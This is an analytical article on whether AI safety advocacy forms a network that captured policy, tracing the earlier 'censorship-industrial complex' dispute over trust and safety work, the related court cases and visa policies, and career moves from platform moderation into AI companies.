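# Is AI safety advocacy a network that captured policy? The critics' case and the evidence

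## The charge against AI safety advocacy and the terms it uses

AI safety advocacy is the effort by nonprofits, university centres, charitable funders and some company staff to make governments and developers guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 critics have accused these groups of forming a single network with undue control over AI policy. In September 2026 Trump administration officials took up the accusation, and it became a national political issue in the United States.

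The Foundation for Freedom Online, a free-speech group, makes the charge most plainly. Its *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) says AI safety "operates as a reinforcing system". In this account, AI companies commission evaluations of their models, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropic programmes subsidise journalists who cover the risks. The resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power, and the people who defined the danger become candidates for those roles. The group worries mainly about speech, because AI systems increasingly answer questions and interpret events, and whoever decides which systems count as "safe" gains some influence over what the public hears.

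Technology investors made a looser form of the charge earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that even attempts to moderate "egregiously terrible" AI output would start a slide towards wider censorship. That October he published a manifesto with a list of enemy ideas, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduced. The list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for one campaign against technology. It also includes "sustainability" and "risk management", which suggests that Andreessen was targeting a general attitude more than any particular set of organisations.

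The officials' criticism was narrower and focused on effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collects their statements. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" and called a plan to place outside evaluators in AI companies "Trust & Safety 2.0" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

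Some scholars and activists on the left describe much the same network. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp wrote of a "general encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) gathered similar complaints from researchers who study AI's present harms. These researchers see the safety camp as better coordinated than their own and better at placing sympathetic people in influential posts. Williams (2026), who wants tighter limits on AI than the movement has won, argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

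When critics with such different aims see the same network, there is some reason to look for one, but they disagree about what it does. Sacks and the Foundation for Freedom Online say it builds controls over AI companies and their products, while AlgorithmWatch says it lets those companies avoid accountability.

### The fields and the movement

Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces the rules on content and conduct at online platforms, such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Eli Sugarman, a former vice president at the Oversight Board, defined it more widely for Project Liberty as efforts by companies and civil society to reduce harm and promote positive effects in online spaces. According to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, the large platforms once took pride in legal and policy teams that could withstand pressure from authoritarian governments.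 The work also extends beyond political speech. The agenda of the *Trust & Safety Research Conference 2025* included talks on sextortion in India, fraud rings in West Africa and the burden on victims who report intimate images shared without consent.

Platform governance is the wider field of researchers, nonprofits and officials concerned with how platforms are run. Its best-known institution is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to protect freedom of expression on its services. The board has begun to look beyond Meta. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reports the board's complaint that AI models may permit too little speech. This counts against the idea that everyone who comes to AI from platform governance does so to restrict speech.

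AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including a loss of human control over it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that does this work, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who study AI's risks sharply criticized the letter because they thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to existing harms.

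Those researchers belong to AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. The AI Now Institute is one of its centres. The institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI safety efforts led by industry technologists are weakening long-established safety standards, with military AI as its main case. The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are both inexact. Bristow and colleagues point out that a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it misidentifies, and that effective altruism is itself a position in ethics. The two camps also back many of the same policy proposals, and they disagree most deeply about how likely AI is to escape human control.

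Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began it in 2009 with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini explain that many followers later turned to AI because they thought it could greatly advance humanity or destroy it, and that a good number took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of the reasoning is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, or even dominate them. On this view, if a catastrophe would prevent vast numbers of future people from ever living, cutting its probability by one percentage point can outweigh almost any benefit to people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgments,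 not based on any record of past cases. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the movement's largest funder of AI safety.

### "Industrial complex" and "capture"

Critics call the alleged network a "safety-industrial complex", a phrase they adapted, like the older "censorship-industrial complex", from President Dwight Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". In his farewell broadcast of January 1961, transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he described the "conjunction of an immense military establishment and a large arms industry" as new in American experience and warned against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". An industrial complex in his sense is a set of public and private bodies that all gain from spending on the same danger, and whose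 combined influence grows as a result. Its members need not conspire, and the danger may be real. Eisenhower took the Soviet threat seriously and thought a permanent arms industry necessary. Proving that a safety-industrial complex exists would therefore not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Eisenhower's second warning is quoted less often but is closer to the charge against AI safety advocacy. He said research had become so costly that government contracts were replacing curiosity as its motive, and he feared that public policy "could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

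The usual theory of policy capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that an industry can profit from the state's power to coerce in four main ways: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers who would take a share of it.

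The public puts up with this because the costs are spread across many people. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Few voters had reason to study a policy that cost each of them so little, while the oil companies had good reason to defend it and could offer politicians the votes and money that parties need. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A later ProMarket retrospective, otherwise respectful, listed this line first among the article's faults, as an overclaim.

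Stigler's theory is hard to apply to AI safety groups. In his standard case the captor is the regulated firm, but an advocacy group has no regulated product and no rivals to keep off the market. Stigler did allow, in a parenthesis, for some "other group of like-minded people" using the state for its purposes, but he built his account around profits. Capture by an advocacy group therefore has to mean something else, and there are three possible meanings.

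The mildest meaning of "capture" is agenda influence, or power over which problems policymakers discuss. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advocates have the most agenda influence in new policy areas, where lawmakers start with little knowledge and the first account they hear can crowd out others. From the opposite side of politics, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied capture by AI companies and governments and found that framing public narratives was among the most common mechanisms. A stronger meaning is control of staffing, where the group's own people, or people it pays, hold the posts responsible for drafting and applying the rules. The strongest is control of decisions, where officials adopt a rule because the group wants it and would have chosen differently without the pressure.

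Stigler's study of truck weight limits is a convenient test, because the railways that pressed for the limits were not the industry being regulated. Trucks began to take freight from American railways in the 1920s, and the railways fought back partly through state regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. The railways probably did influence the agenda, although legislators also had their own reason to raise the subject, because heavy trucks damaged roads. Stigler offered no evidence about staffing, and the railways could have got what they wanted without any allies in state highway departments.

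Control of decisions is where his evidence lies, and it is uneven in strength. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road damage cannot explain why a second station should halve the load. For the country as a whole Stigler estimated an equation:

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of roads with a high-quality surface)

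All three factors raised the weight limit, as Stigler had predicted. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways feared them less where rail hauls were long, and good roads could bear them. The equation accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Railways were evidently one influence among several. Stigler also said this part of his study showed only that rules corresponded to interests, and that the political process behind this was a separate question. The same caution applies when an AI law matches what a safety group asked for.

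### Six claims in one

People who say that AI safety advocacy captured policy usually assert several things together. Taken apart, the argument has six claims.

1. The groups are connected. They share funders, staff and board members, which grant records and career histories can confirm.
2. They descend from trust and safety. The Foundation for Freedom Online calls some AI safety experts "regulatory migrants" from work against disinformation. A few such careers would not establish the descent of a whole field.
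3. They act in concert. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about AI, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, saw an orchestrated media strategy by "an organized ideological group". Evidence for this would be plans or messages, since people who share a belief often behave alike without any.
4. They have privileged access to government. Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship of Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows a channel, though not what passed along it.
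5. Policy followed their wishes. The test is to compare everything the groups asked for, including what they failed to get, with what governments did.
6. Someone profits. Critics name different winners. The Foundation for Freedom Online points to evaluators and regulators, who would gain power. The R Street Institute points to large AI companies, which can bear the cost of rules that would sink smaller rivals, and it adds that it would be unfair to accuse the advocates themselves of seeking capture.

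Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, researchers can be closely connected without acting in concert. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Safety researchers are thus a tight cluster, but so are the ethics researchers who complain about them, and co-authorship is not evidence of a joint political plan in either group. Concerted action also need not be secret or successful.

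Access to policymakers also does not guarantee results. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have access in Washington, issued loud warnings about AI, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Conversely, a legislature may pass a rule that an advocacy group wanted because voters wanted it too.

Who profits from a rule is a poor guide to the motives behind it. The economist Sam Peltzman observed that even rules with real health or safety benefits can favour large firms (summarised in the blog Conversable Economist, 2022). American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. They would have this advantage even if no drug company had ever lobbied for the requirement.

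A background in social media moderation does not show whether a person or group belongs to the network critics describe. A former content moderator who now keeps fraudsters off a chatbot may have no tie to effective altruism or its funders. A safety group whose founders never worked on social media could still have funding from Coefficient Giving, alumni in the Senate and its preferred clauses in a bill.

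## Trust and safety, and the earlier charge of a censorship complex

The charge that AI safety advocates form a self-serving network follows an earlier one about social media. Starting in 2022, several journalists and Republican politicians argued that platform moderators, university researchers and federal agencies had built a "censorship-industrial complex" to suppress lawful speech. Congress, the courts and the State Department have since dealt with that claim, so there is far more evidence about it than about the one concerning AI safety.

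### How trust and safety became a profession

Every platform that publishes its users' posts has to decide which ones to carry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) on visas for people in this field, listed the usual options: leave a post alone, move it lower in the feed, attach a warning label or take it down. Companies make different choices. X allows graphic images if they are labeled and not prominently displayed, Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users in 2025, and Bluesky lets each user subscribe to outside services that hide or flag posts.

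The name "trust and safety" comes from online marketplaces. eBay used it around 2000 for the staff who dealt with fraud between buyers and sellers, and social networks later adopted it for their moderation teams. Fraud and spam are still a large part of the job. Meta, for example, has reported removing hundreds of millions of fake accounts in a single quarter. Disputes over political speech are a small share of the work by volume but cause most of the public controversy.

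As the teams grew, staff at different companies began to organise. The Trust & Safety Professional Association was founded in 2020 and has held an annual conference, TrustCon, since 2022. Universities had entered the field in 2019, when Stanford opened its Internet Observatory and the University of Washington opened its Center for an Informed Public. The Stanford centre also ran a peer-reviewed journal and a research conference, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Outside researchers and the companies often clashed. In 2022 academics and nonprofits formed the Coalition for Independent Technology Research after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers stop studying how disinformation spread on its service. The coalition now has about 500 members in 47 countries.

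Contact between the platforms and government increased after Russian operatives interfered in the 2016 presidential election. The federal government declared election systems critical infrastructure. By 2020, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021), the nonprofit Center for Internet Security was collecting local election officials' reports of false posts and passing them to the platforms. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped with the reporting.

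### The Twitter Files and the House subcommittee

Conservatives complained about content moderation before the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" existed. In 2020 Twitter attached a fact-check to one of President Trump's posts about mail-in voting, and in response he issued an executive order condemning "selective censorship" by platforms.

The phrase "censorship complex" came out of the Twitter Files. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave a few writers access to its internal messages, which they published in threads starting that December. Matt Taibbi's first thread covered the company's decision, shortly before the 2020 election, to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Later threads showed FBI agents and other officials regularly sending Twitter lists of posts and accounts to review. Michael Shellenberger, another of the writers, coined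 the phrase for the wider system he believed was behind these messages.

In January 2023 the new Republican majority in the House created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. Jordan summed up its case two years later at a hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025). He described the complex as "big government working with big universities" and with other agencies to press technology companies into censoring Americans.

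Jordan's leading exhibit was an email from the third day of the Biden administration, in which a White House official asked Twitter to remove a tweet "ASAP". The tweet, by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linked the death of the baseball player Hank Aaron to a "wave of suspicious deaths" after vaccination. Jordan also relied on an August 2024 letter from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote that the administration had pressed his company to censor posts about Covid-19. He said he regretted not objecting more openly, but that the final decisions had been Meta's.

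Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that platforms are private speakers and may refuse material as newspapers do. He entered into the record press reports that Trump's first administration had also asked Twitter and Facebook to take down posts, including one by the model Chrissy Teigen. If those reports are right, officials of both parties pressured the platforms. That weakens the claim of a partisan scheme, but the concern about government pressure on platforms remains.

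Jordan defined the censorship complex very broadly. The bodies he was pleased to call "out of business" included an alliance of advertisers, which he accused of depriving conservative sites of revenue, and Climate Action 100, an investor group that presses companies over oil and gas emissions.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory and the 2020 election

The Stanford Internet Observatory became the critics' main example because of its work in 2020. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, directed it, and Renée DiResta managed its research. That summer, four students whom the observatory had funded to work as volunteer interns at CISA told its leaders that no federal agency was responsible for answering false claims about voting that began inside the United States, and suggested that an outside group could do it. The observatory consulted CISA and others, then joined with the University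 of Washington centre, the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab to launch the Election Integrity Partnership 100 days before the vote.

The partnership organised its work by "tickets", which its analysts and certain outside partners could open when they found a suspicious claim. A junior analyst first checked whether the claim was in scope, meaning it gave false voting instructions, frightened people away from the polls, encouraged fraud or attacked the result without evidence. Insults to a candidate's character did not qualify. A senior analyst then traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread. If a post seemed to break a platform's published rules, staff added that platform's representative to the ticket, and the company decided what to do. One ticket from October 2020 concerned a well-meant message about marks on ballots. People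 were copying it all over Facebook, but it was misleading in some places.

By the end, about 120 analysts had processed 639 tickets, 72% of which concerned attacks on the legitimacy of the result. In December 2020 the partnership checked all 4,832 web addresses listed in the tickets. Platforms had labeled 21% of them and put a warning screen in front of 1%. Another 13%, about 630 addresses, were gone. Users had deleted some of these posts themselves, and the check could not distinguish those deletions from removals by platforms. The other 65% showed no visible action. The check also could not detect when a platform had shown a post to fewer people.

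In a report quoted by The Free Press, House Republicans alleged that the partnership had let the federal government "launder its censorship activities". The First Amendment forbids the government to suppress lawful opinions, so on this theory officials who wanted posts removed needed someone else to make the request. The critics saw the gap that the students had noticed as a limit on government, which the partnership helped officials get around.

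Some of the partnership's own figures support the suspicion. The Center for Internet Security, which receives funding from the Department of Homeland Security, according to ADN America, filed 16% of the tickets. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda, also filed some, and ADN America complained that the partnership later left this out of a public statement. But the partnership's own members opened 79% of the tickets. Those from the Center for Internet Security came mostly from election officials and included reports of phishing emails and a fake Kentucky election website. InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site, concluded that no evidence had emerged of collusion with any government agency, but added that most of the flagged addresses came from right-of-centre sources.

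That imbalance could reflect bias, or it could reflect who was spreading false claims about the election. The Election Integrity Partnership identified the main repeat spreaders as verified accounts of partisan outlets, influencers and political figures, including Trump and his family. Its data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because its analysts chose where to look. They acknowledged that they had prioritized swing states and had found more on platforms that were easier to search.

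Stamos and DiResta said the attacks on their work had no merit. In a statement carried by NPR (2024), they accused House chairmen of trying to suppress protected research, which they called "a quintessential example of the weaponization of government". Each side was now accusing the other of violating the First Amendment.

Conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times, and the defence cost Stanford millions of dollars. According to Platformer, Jordan's committee included students in its demands for documents and published their names. Stamos left in November 2023, and DiResta left in June 2024 when her contract was not renewed. Others in the eight-person team were told to look for new jobs. Election research ended, but the child safety work, the journal and the conference continued under Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor.

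Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory, and the observatory blamed founding grants that were about to run out. Jordan took the credit, posting "Free speech wins again!" (Jackson, 2024, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*). Taibbi (2024), in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?*, wondered whether the win was illusory. The observatory's explanation and Jordan's are compatible, since few donors want to fund a laboratory that is under subpoena. The federal court in Washington later wrote that the observatory had lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the congressional inquiry and private lawsuits.

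### What the courts decided

The main lawsuit began in 2022 as *Missouri v. Biden*. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals claimed that federal officials had coerced platforms into restricting posts about Covid-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. Judge Terry Doughty of the federal court in western Louisiana ruled for them in 2023 and ordered officials to stop. The court of appeals applied the order to fewer officials but agreed with his finding that "unrelenting pressure" had probably led to the suppression of millions of posts.

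In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to harm them again. The majority held that none of them had. The platforms had their own rules and reasons to moderate, and they had started restricting some of this material before officials contacted them, so it was very hard to tell which removals the government had caused.

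The question of coercion therefore stayed open. If an official threatens a company and the company removes a post that its own rules already banned, the post's author may never be able to prove that the threat made a difference. *Murthy* does not prove that no censorship took place, nor can the lower courts' findings be treated as established. The majority remarked in a footnote that many of Doughty's findings of fact appeared to be clearly erroneous. The three dissenters reached the merits and called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

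The parties settled in March 2026, and Particle News reported that Doughty approved the agreement. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish five named platforms to make them suppress lawful posts. It also bars these officials from dictating or vetoing moderation decisions. The ban lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still send platforms information or call a post false, as long as they make no threat.

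Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and was by then a senator, presented the settlement as a verdict. His office claimed in a press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. To prevent that reading, the parties agreed in the decree that it is not evidence or an admission on any issue of fact or law unless its text explicitly says otherwise.

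The settlement would be weak evidence even without the clause, because the two sides no longer disagreed. President Trump had declared on his first day back in office that the previous administration "trampled free speech rights". Two of the original plaintiffs, the health researchers Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, had left the suit to take posts in the health agencies they were suing. In May 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) also settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

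### Visa restrictions on people in the field

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. An internal memorandum gave examples of such conduct, including threatening arrests over posts on American platforms and fining the companies that run them. In July a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and several of his colleagues and relatives became the first people to lose their visas.

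In December the State Department extended the policy from officials to a whole occupation. A cable told consular officers reviewing applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, to search applicants' careers for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", and to pursue a refusal if they found any. Later that month, after the European Commission fined X about $140 million, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under European law. The others ran nonprofits. Imran Ahmed's group publishes research on online hate, Clare Melford's rated news sites for their risk of disinformation, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg help Germans get abusive posts about them removed. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident and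 had to obtain a court order against his detention.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research challenged the policy in court in March 2026. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped attending conferences, and it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On July 14, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans. The government's lawyers assured him that someone who simply argued for more moderation had "nothing to fear", but they could not connect the nonprofit leaders to any foreign government's power. He found that in practice the policy threatened people who wanted more moderation and left alone those who wanted less, which is viewpoint discrimination that the First Amendment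 almost always forbids.

Boasberg found only that the policy was likely unconstitutional and did not rule on the five individuals. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the coalition, reports in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the policy remains suspended and that the court has yet to rule on a request to clarify its order.

### The rebuttal beside the documents

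The most sweeping rebuttal is Techdirt's *The Censorship Industrial Complex Didn’t Exist Until The People Who Invented It* (2026), by the site's founder, Mike Masnick. Masnick had spent years criticising attempts to ban disinformation, and he agrees that politicians pressed companies to remove speech. But he rejects the claim that governments and technology companies took part in a vast collaboration. In his view, the people promoting that claim called any effort to make websites safer censorship, then asserted that the government was behind it. He draws on an investigation by Type Investigations and MIT Technology Review, whose examples of work that critics relabelled as censorship include counting sexualised images made without consent, helping victims of stalking, and finding foreign agents who pose as American voters.

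Masnick puts much of the blame on Mike Benz, who worked at the State Department for a few months after the 2020 election. Benz later founded the Foundation for Freedom Online, the group that now makes the charge against AI safety. Masnick's attacks on Benz's past are a reason to check Benz's claims, but they are not evidence of whether a given email was a threat.

The critics' best documents are harder to dismiss than Masnick suggests, though they prove less than Jordan claimed. The White House email and Zuckerberg's letter are good evidence that officials pushed companies to remove lawful posts, but neither shows university researchers or nonprofits playing the role Jordan described. The Election Integrity Partnership's records show plenty of contact between researchers, officials and platforms, but no order or threat from the government, and the platforms took no action on about two-thirds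 of the listed addresses. A critic who combines this evidence into a single "complex" has to assume that the officials who pressured the companies also directed the researchers, which neither the Supreme Court nor the consent decree established.

### The pattern of argument

The case against the Stanford researchers had four parts, and critics of AI safety later used all of them.

The first evidence offered for the charge was shared funding. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation supported both university centres in the partnership, and some of its researchers had money from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026), Representative Harriet Hageman, who sat on Jordan's subcommittee, still accuses the agency of paying universities and nonprofits millions of dollars for AI tools to censor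 speech and of hiding its role. Shared funding is weak evidence of who gives the instructions, especially when a few foundations pay for most of a small field.

Critics next pointed to shared staff, such as Stamos, who moved from Facebook to Stanford, and the students who interned at CISA. They also pointed to contact with government. Their evidence was strongest on this point because the partnership had described its meetings and tickets in its own report. Readers can use those records to examine who requested what and how often the platforms agreed.

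Finally, critics attacked the partnership's claim to neutral expertise. The partnership presented "misinformation" as something that trained analysts could identify by a set procedure, and when it measured how often its coders agreed with one another, they agreed fairly well. But agreement among colleagues cannot show that a category is politically neutral, and the partnership had an outside fact-check for only about 42% of its tickets. Critics could reasonably ask who had given these analysts the authority to sort true from false. They can ask the same about whoever decides that an AI model is "safe", and Jordan's subcommittee had already turned to AI in a December 2024 report.

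## Whether trust and safety people and ideas moved into AI policy

Marc Andreessen linked AI safety to content moderation eighteen months before the subcommittee's report did, and two more versions of the argument appeared within four days of each other in September 2026. According to all four, AI policy inherited something from the social media years. They differ on what it inherited, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

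### Four versions of the claim

Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Only a short passage concerns trust and safety. Andreessen, a longtime director of Facebook's parent company, wrote that he had a "front row seat" to the fights over moderation and had watched agencies and activists press for ever wider restrictions. He expected the same to happen with "AI alignment" because, he wrote, concerns about hate speech and misinformation were "being directly transferred" to AI.

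His evidence is an analogy and his own experience. He names nobody who moved from a platform to an AI company or a policy post. He says the supporters of both causes come from the same narrow slice of America's "coastal elites", and there is some evidence for this. Fortune's Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and 75% were white, with an average age of about 32. But a shared background and politics don't show that one group grew out of the other.

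Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had recently interviewed Andreessen, replied that month that Andreessen had confused the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI with those of trust and safety staff, and had not engaged with the first group. Patel's criticism is mostly right, though a little unfair. Andreessen does discuss extinction and harmful speech as separate risks, and he says that the "original AI safety people" resented the newcomers.

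He goes wrong on the history. He says that people who feared extinction spoke of "AI safety" and people worried about social harms spoke of "AI alignment", but researchers who feared losing control of AI had been using "alignment" since about 2014 for the problem of getting a machine to pursue the goals its makers intended. He also gives two origins for the concern about harmful speech, first calling it a branch of the AI risk movement and then an import from social media. The second is more plausible, and if it is right, the concern did not start with AI safety.

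The House Judiciary Committee's December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, gave the federal government the central role. Its main evidence was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and federal grants for research into tools against misinformation. This is firmer evidence than an analogy, but it concerns bias and misinformation, which are the subjects of AI ethics and platform governance, and it does little to connect either field with the people who warn about loss of control. A Senate Commerce Committee document makes a similar claim about CISA, the homeland security agency that had dealt with the platforms. It warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning from social media to AI, and says Congress should remember CISA's history before creating any AI agency. The warning is sensible to consider when designing an agency, but it is a prediction.

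Sacks made the boldest version of this claim in a post on X on September 18, 2026, which a user of the conservative forum Free Republic excerpted the next day. He said that platforms created trust and safety teams during the panics over Russia and Covid "to censor conservative and dissident voices", and that Elon Musk exposed them by buying Twitter. He said that "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company would now do the same job and complain to the press whenever they did not get their way.

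As evidence, Sacks cited the Twitter Files and linked to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms under which outside testers should work inside AI companies. He named no person, funder or document that connects the two. His dates are also wrong, since eBay had a trust and safety team around 2000, long before either panic. He also called the newcomers "EA minders", which ties them to effective altruism and makes them a different group from Twitter's old moderators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics were also linking them to effective altruism that week.

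His argument works better as a comparison of roles. In both cases, he thinks, outsiders with no public mandate gain power over a company's product. That could be true even if no moderator moved into AI policy. But his account fits badly with the letter's opening, where the signatories welcome calls by the heads of AI companies for embedded evaluators. One of the posts they link to is by Musk.

Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online published its article on the "AI safety blob", the only one of the four versions built around named people. It says that people and institutions that "sought to govern speech on social media" are now helping to shape the rules for AI. Its main example is the researcher Aviv Ovadya. It also points to the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad. The endowment published a report on AI rules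 in 2023, based partly on a private workshop in Buenos Aires, and published a collection of essays on AI and democracy in 2024. The article also attacks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on two grounds that don't connect it with content moderation: its chief executive has supported open borders, and it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

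### The case of Aviv Ovadya

Ovadya is relevant because he worked on both subjects. According to the Foundation for Freedom Online, he "lobbied for censorship of Donald Trump on Facebook" in 2021 and became an adviser to OpenAI in 2023.

The first half of that description leaves out the circumstances. Facebook had suspended Trump after the Capitol riot in January 2021 and had asked its Oversight Board to review the decision. Ovadya sent the board a list of alternatives to restoring or banning the account. Facebook could hold Trump's posts for seven days, limit how often he posted, require an expert to review his posts, or switch off recommendations, comments and resharing. Each option would have restricted Trump more than full restoration but less than the suspension then in force. "Lobbied for censorship" is a fair description only if every restriction short of full restoration counts as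 censorship.

One of his ideas, which he called "literacy friction", deserves the criticism it got. People who wanted to see material that broke the rules might first have to watch an instructional video and answer questions about it. The suggested topics included elections, disinformation and managing anger. Plenty of people with no sympathy for Trump would object to being tested before they could read what a politician wrote.

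The OpenAI post was modest. On May 25, 2023, the company put Ovadya on a committee that advised on applications to Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The programme did deal with speech, since applicants could ask how an assistant should discuss public figures and disputed viewpoints, or which kinds of content a developer should refuse to produce. But advising on grant applications carries much less influence than deciding what ChatGPT may say. The programme was also meant to take some of these decisions away from experts, though a sceptic could answer that whoever designs a public consultation has considerable influence over its result.

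The foundation adds that Ovadya was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created the Hamilton 68 dashboard. Critics say the dashboard wrongly labelled ordinary Americans as Russian bots. The foundation does not say that Ovadya worked on it, so his fellowship adds little to the foundation's case.

Ovadya therefore did move from platform governance to AI governance. He later wrote about AI alignment and international agreements in the Journal of Democracy, subjects close to the concerns of AI safety. The foundation overstates the connection by calling him an "AI safety researcher", because his main subject in both periods was how to involve the public in decisions about technology. He was also an outside researcher, and people who had enforced content rules for a living would be stronger evidence for the claim of descent.

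### From platform teams to AI companies

Some trust and safety people did move to AI companies. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's early content standards, ran community policy at Airbnb, and led trust and safety at OpenAI from early 2022 until July 2023. Ben Nimmo investigated influence campaigns at Graphika, one of the four partners in the Election Integrity Partnership, then did the same work at Facebook, and joined OpenAI in 2024 to study how propagandists use its models. Nimmo is a much better example than Ovadya of a direct link between the 2020 election work and an AI company.

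The reasons for such moves are ordinary. A company with hundreds of millions of users attracts fraudsters, stalkers and propagandists whether it runs a social network or a chatbot, and it wants staff who have dealt with them before. Many such people were looking for work. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, describe technology companies firing trust and safety personnel and removing safety features. They think the profession is becoming a branch of compliance, with paperwork replacing its earlier collaborations on user safety.

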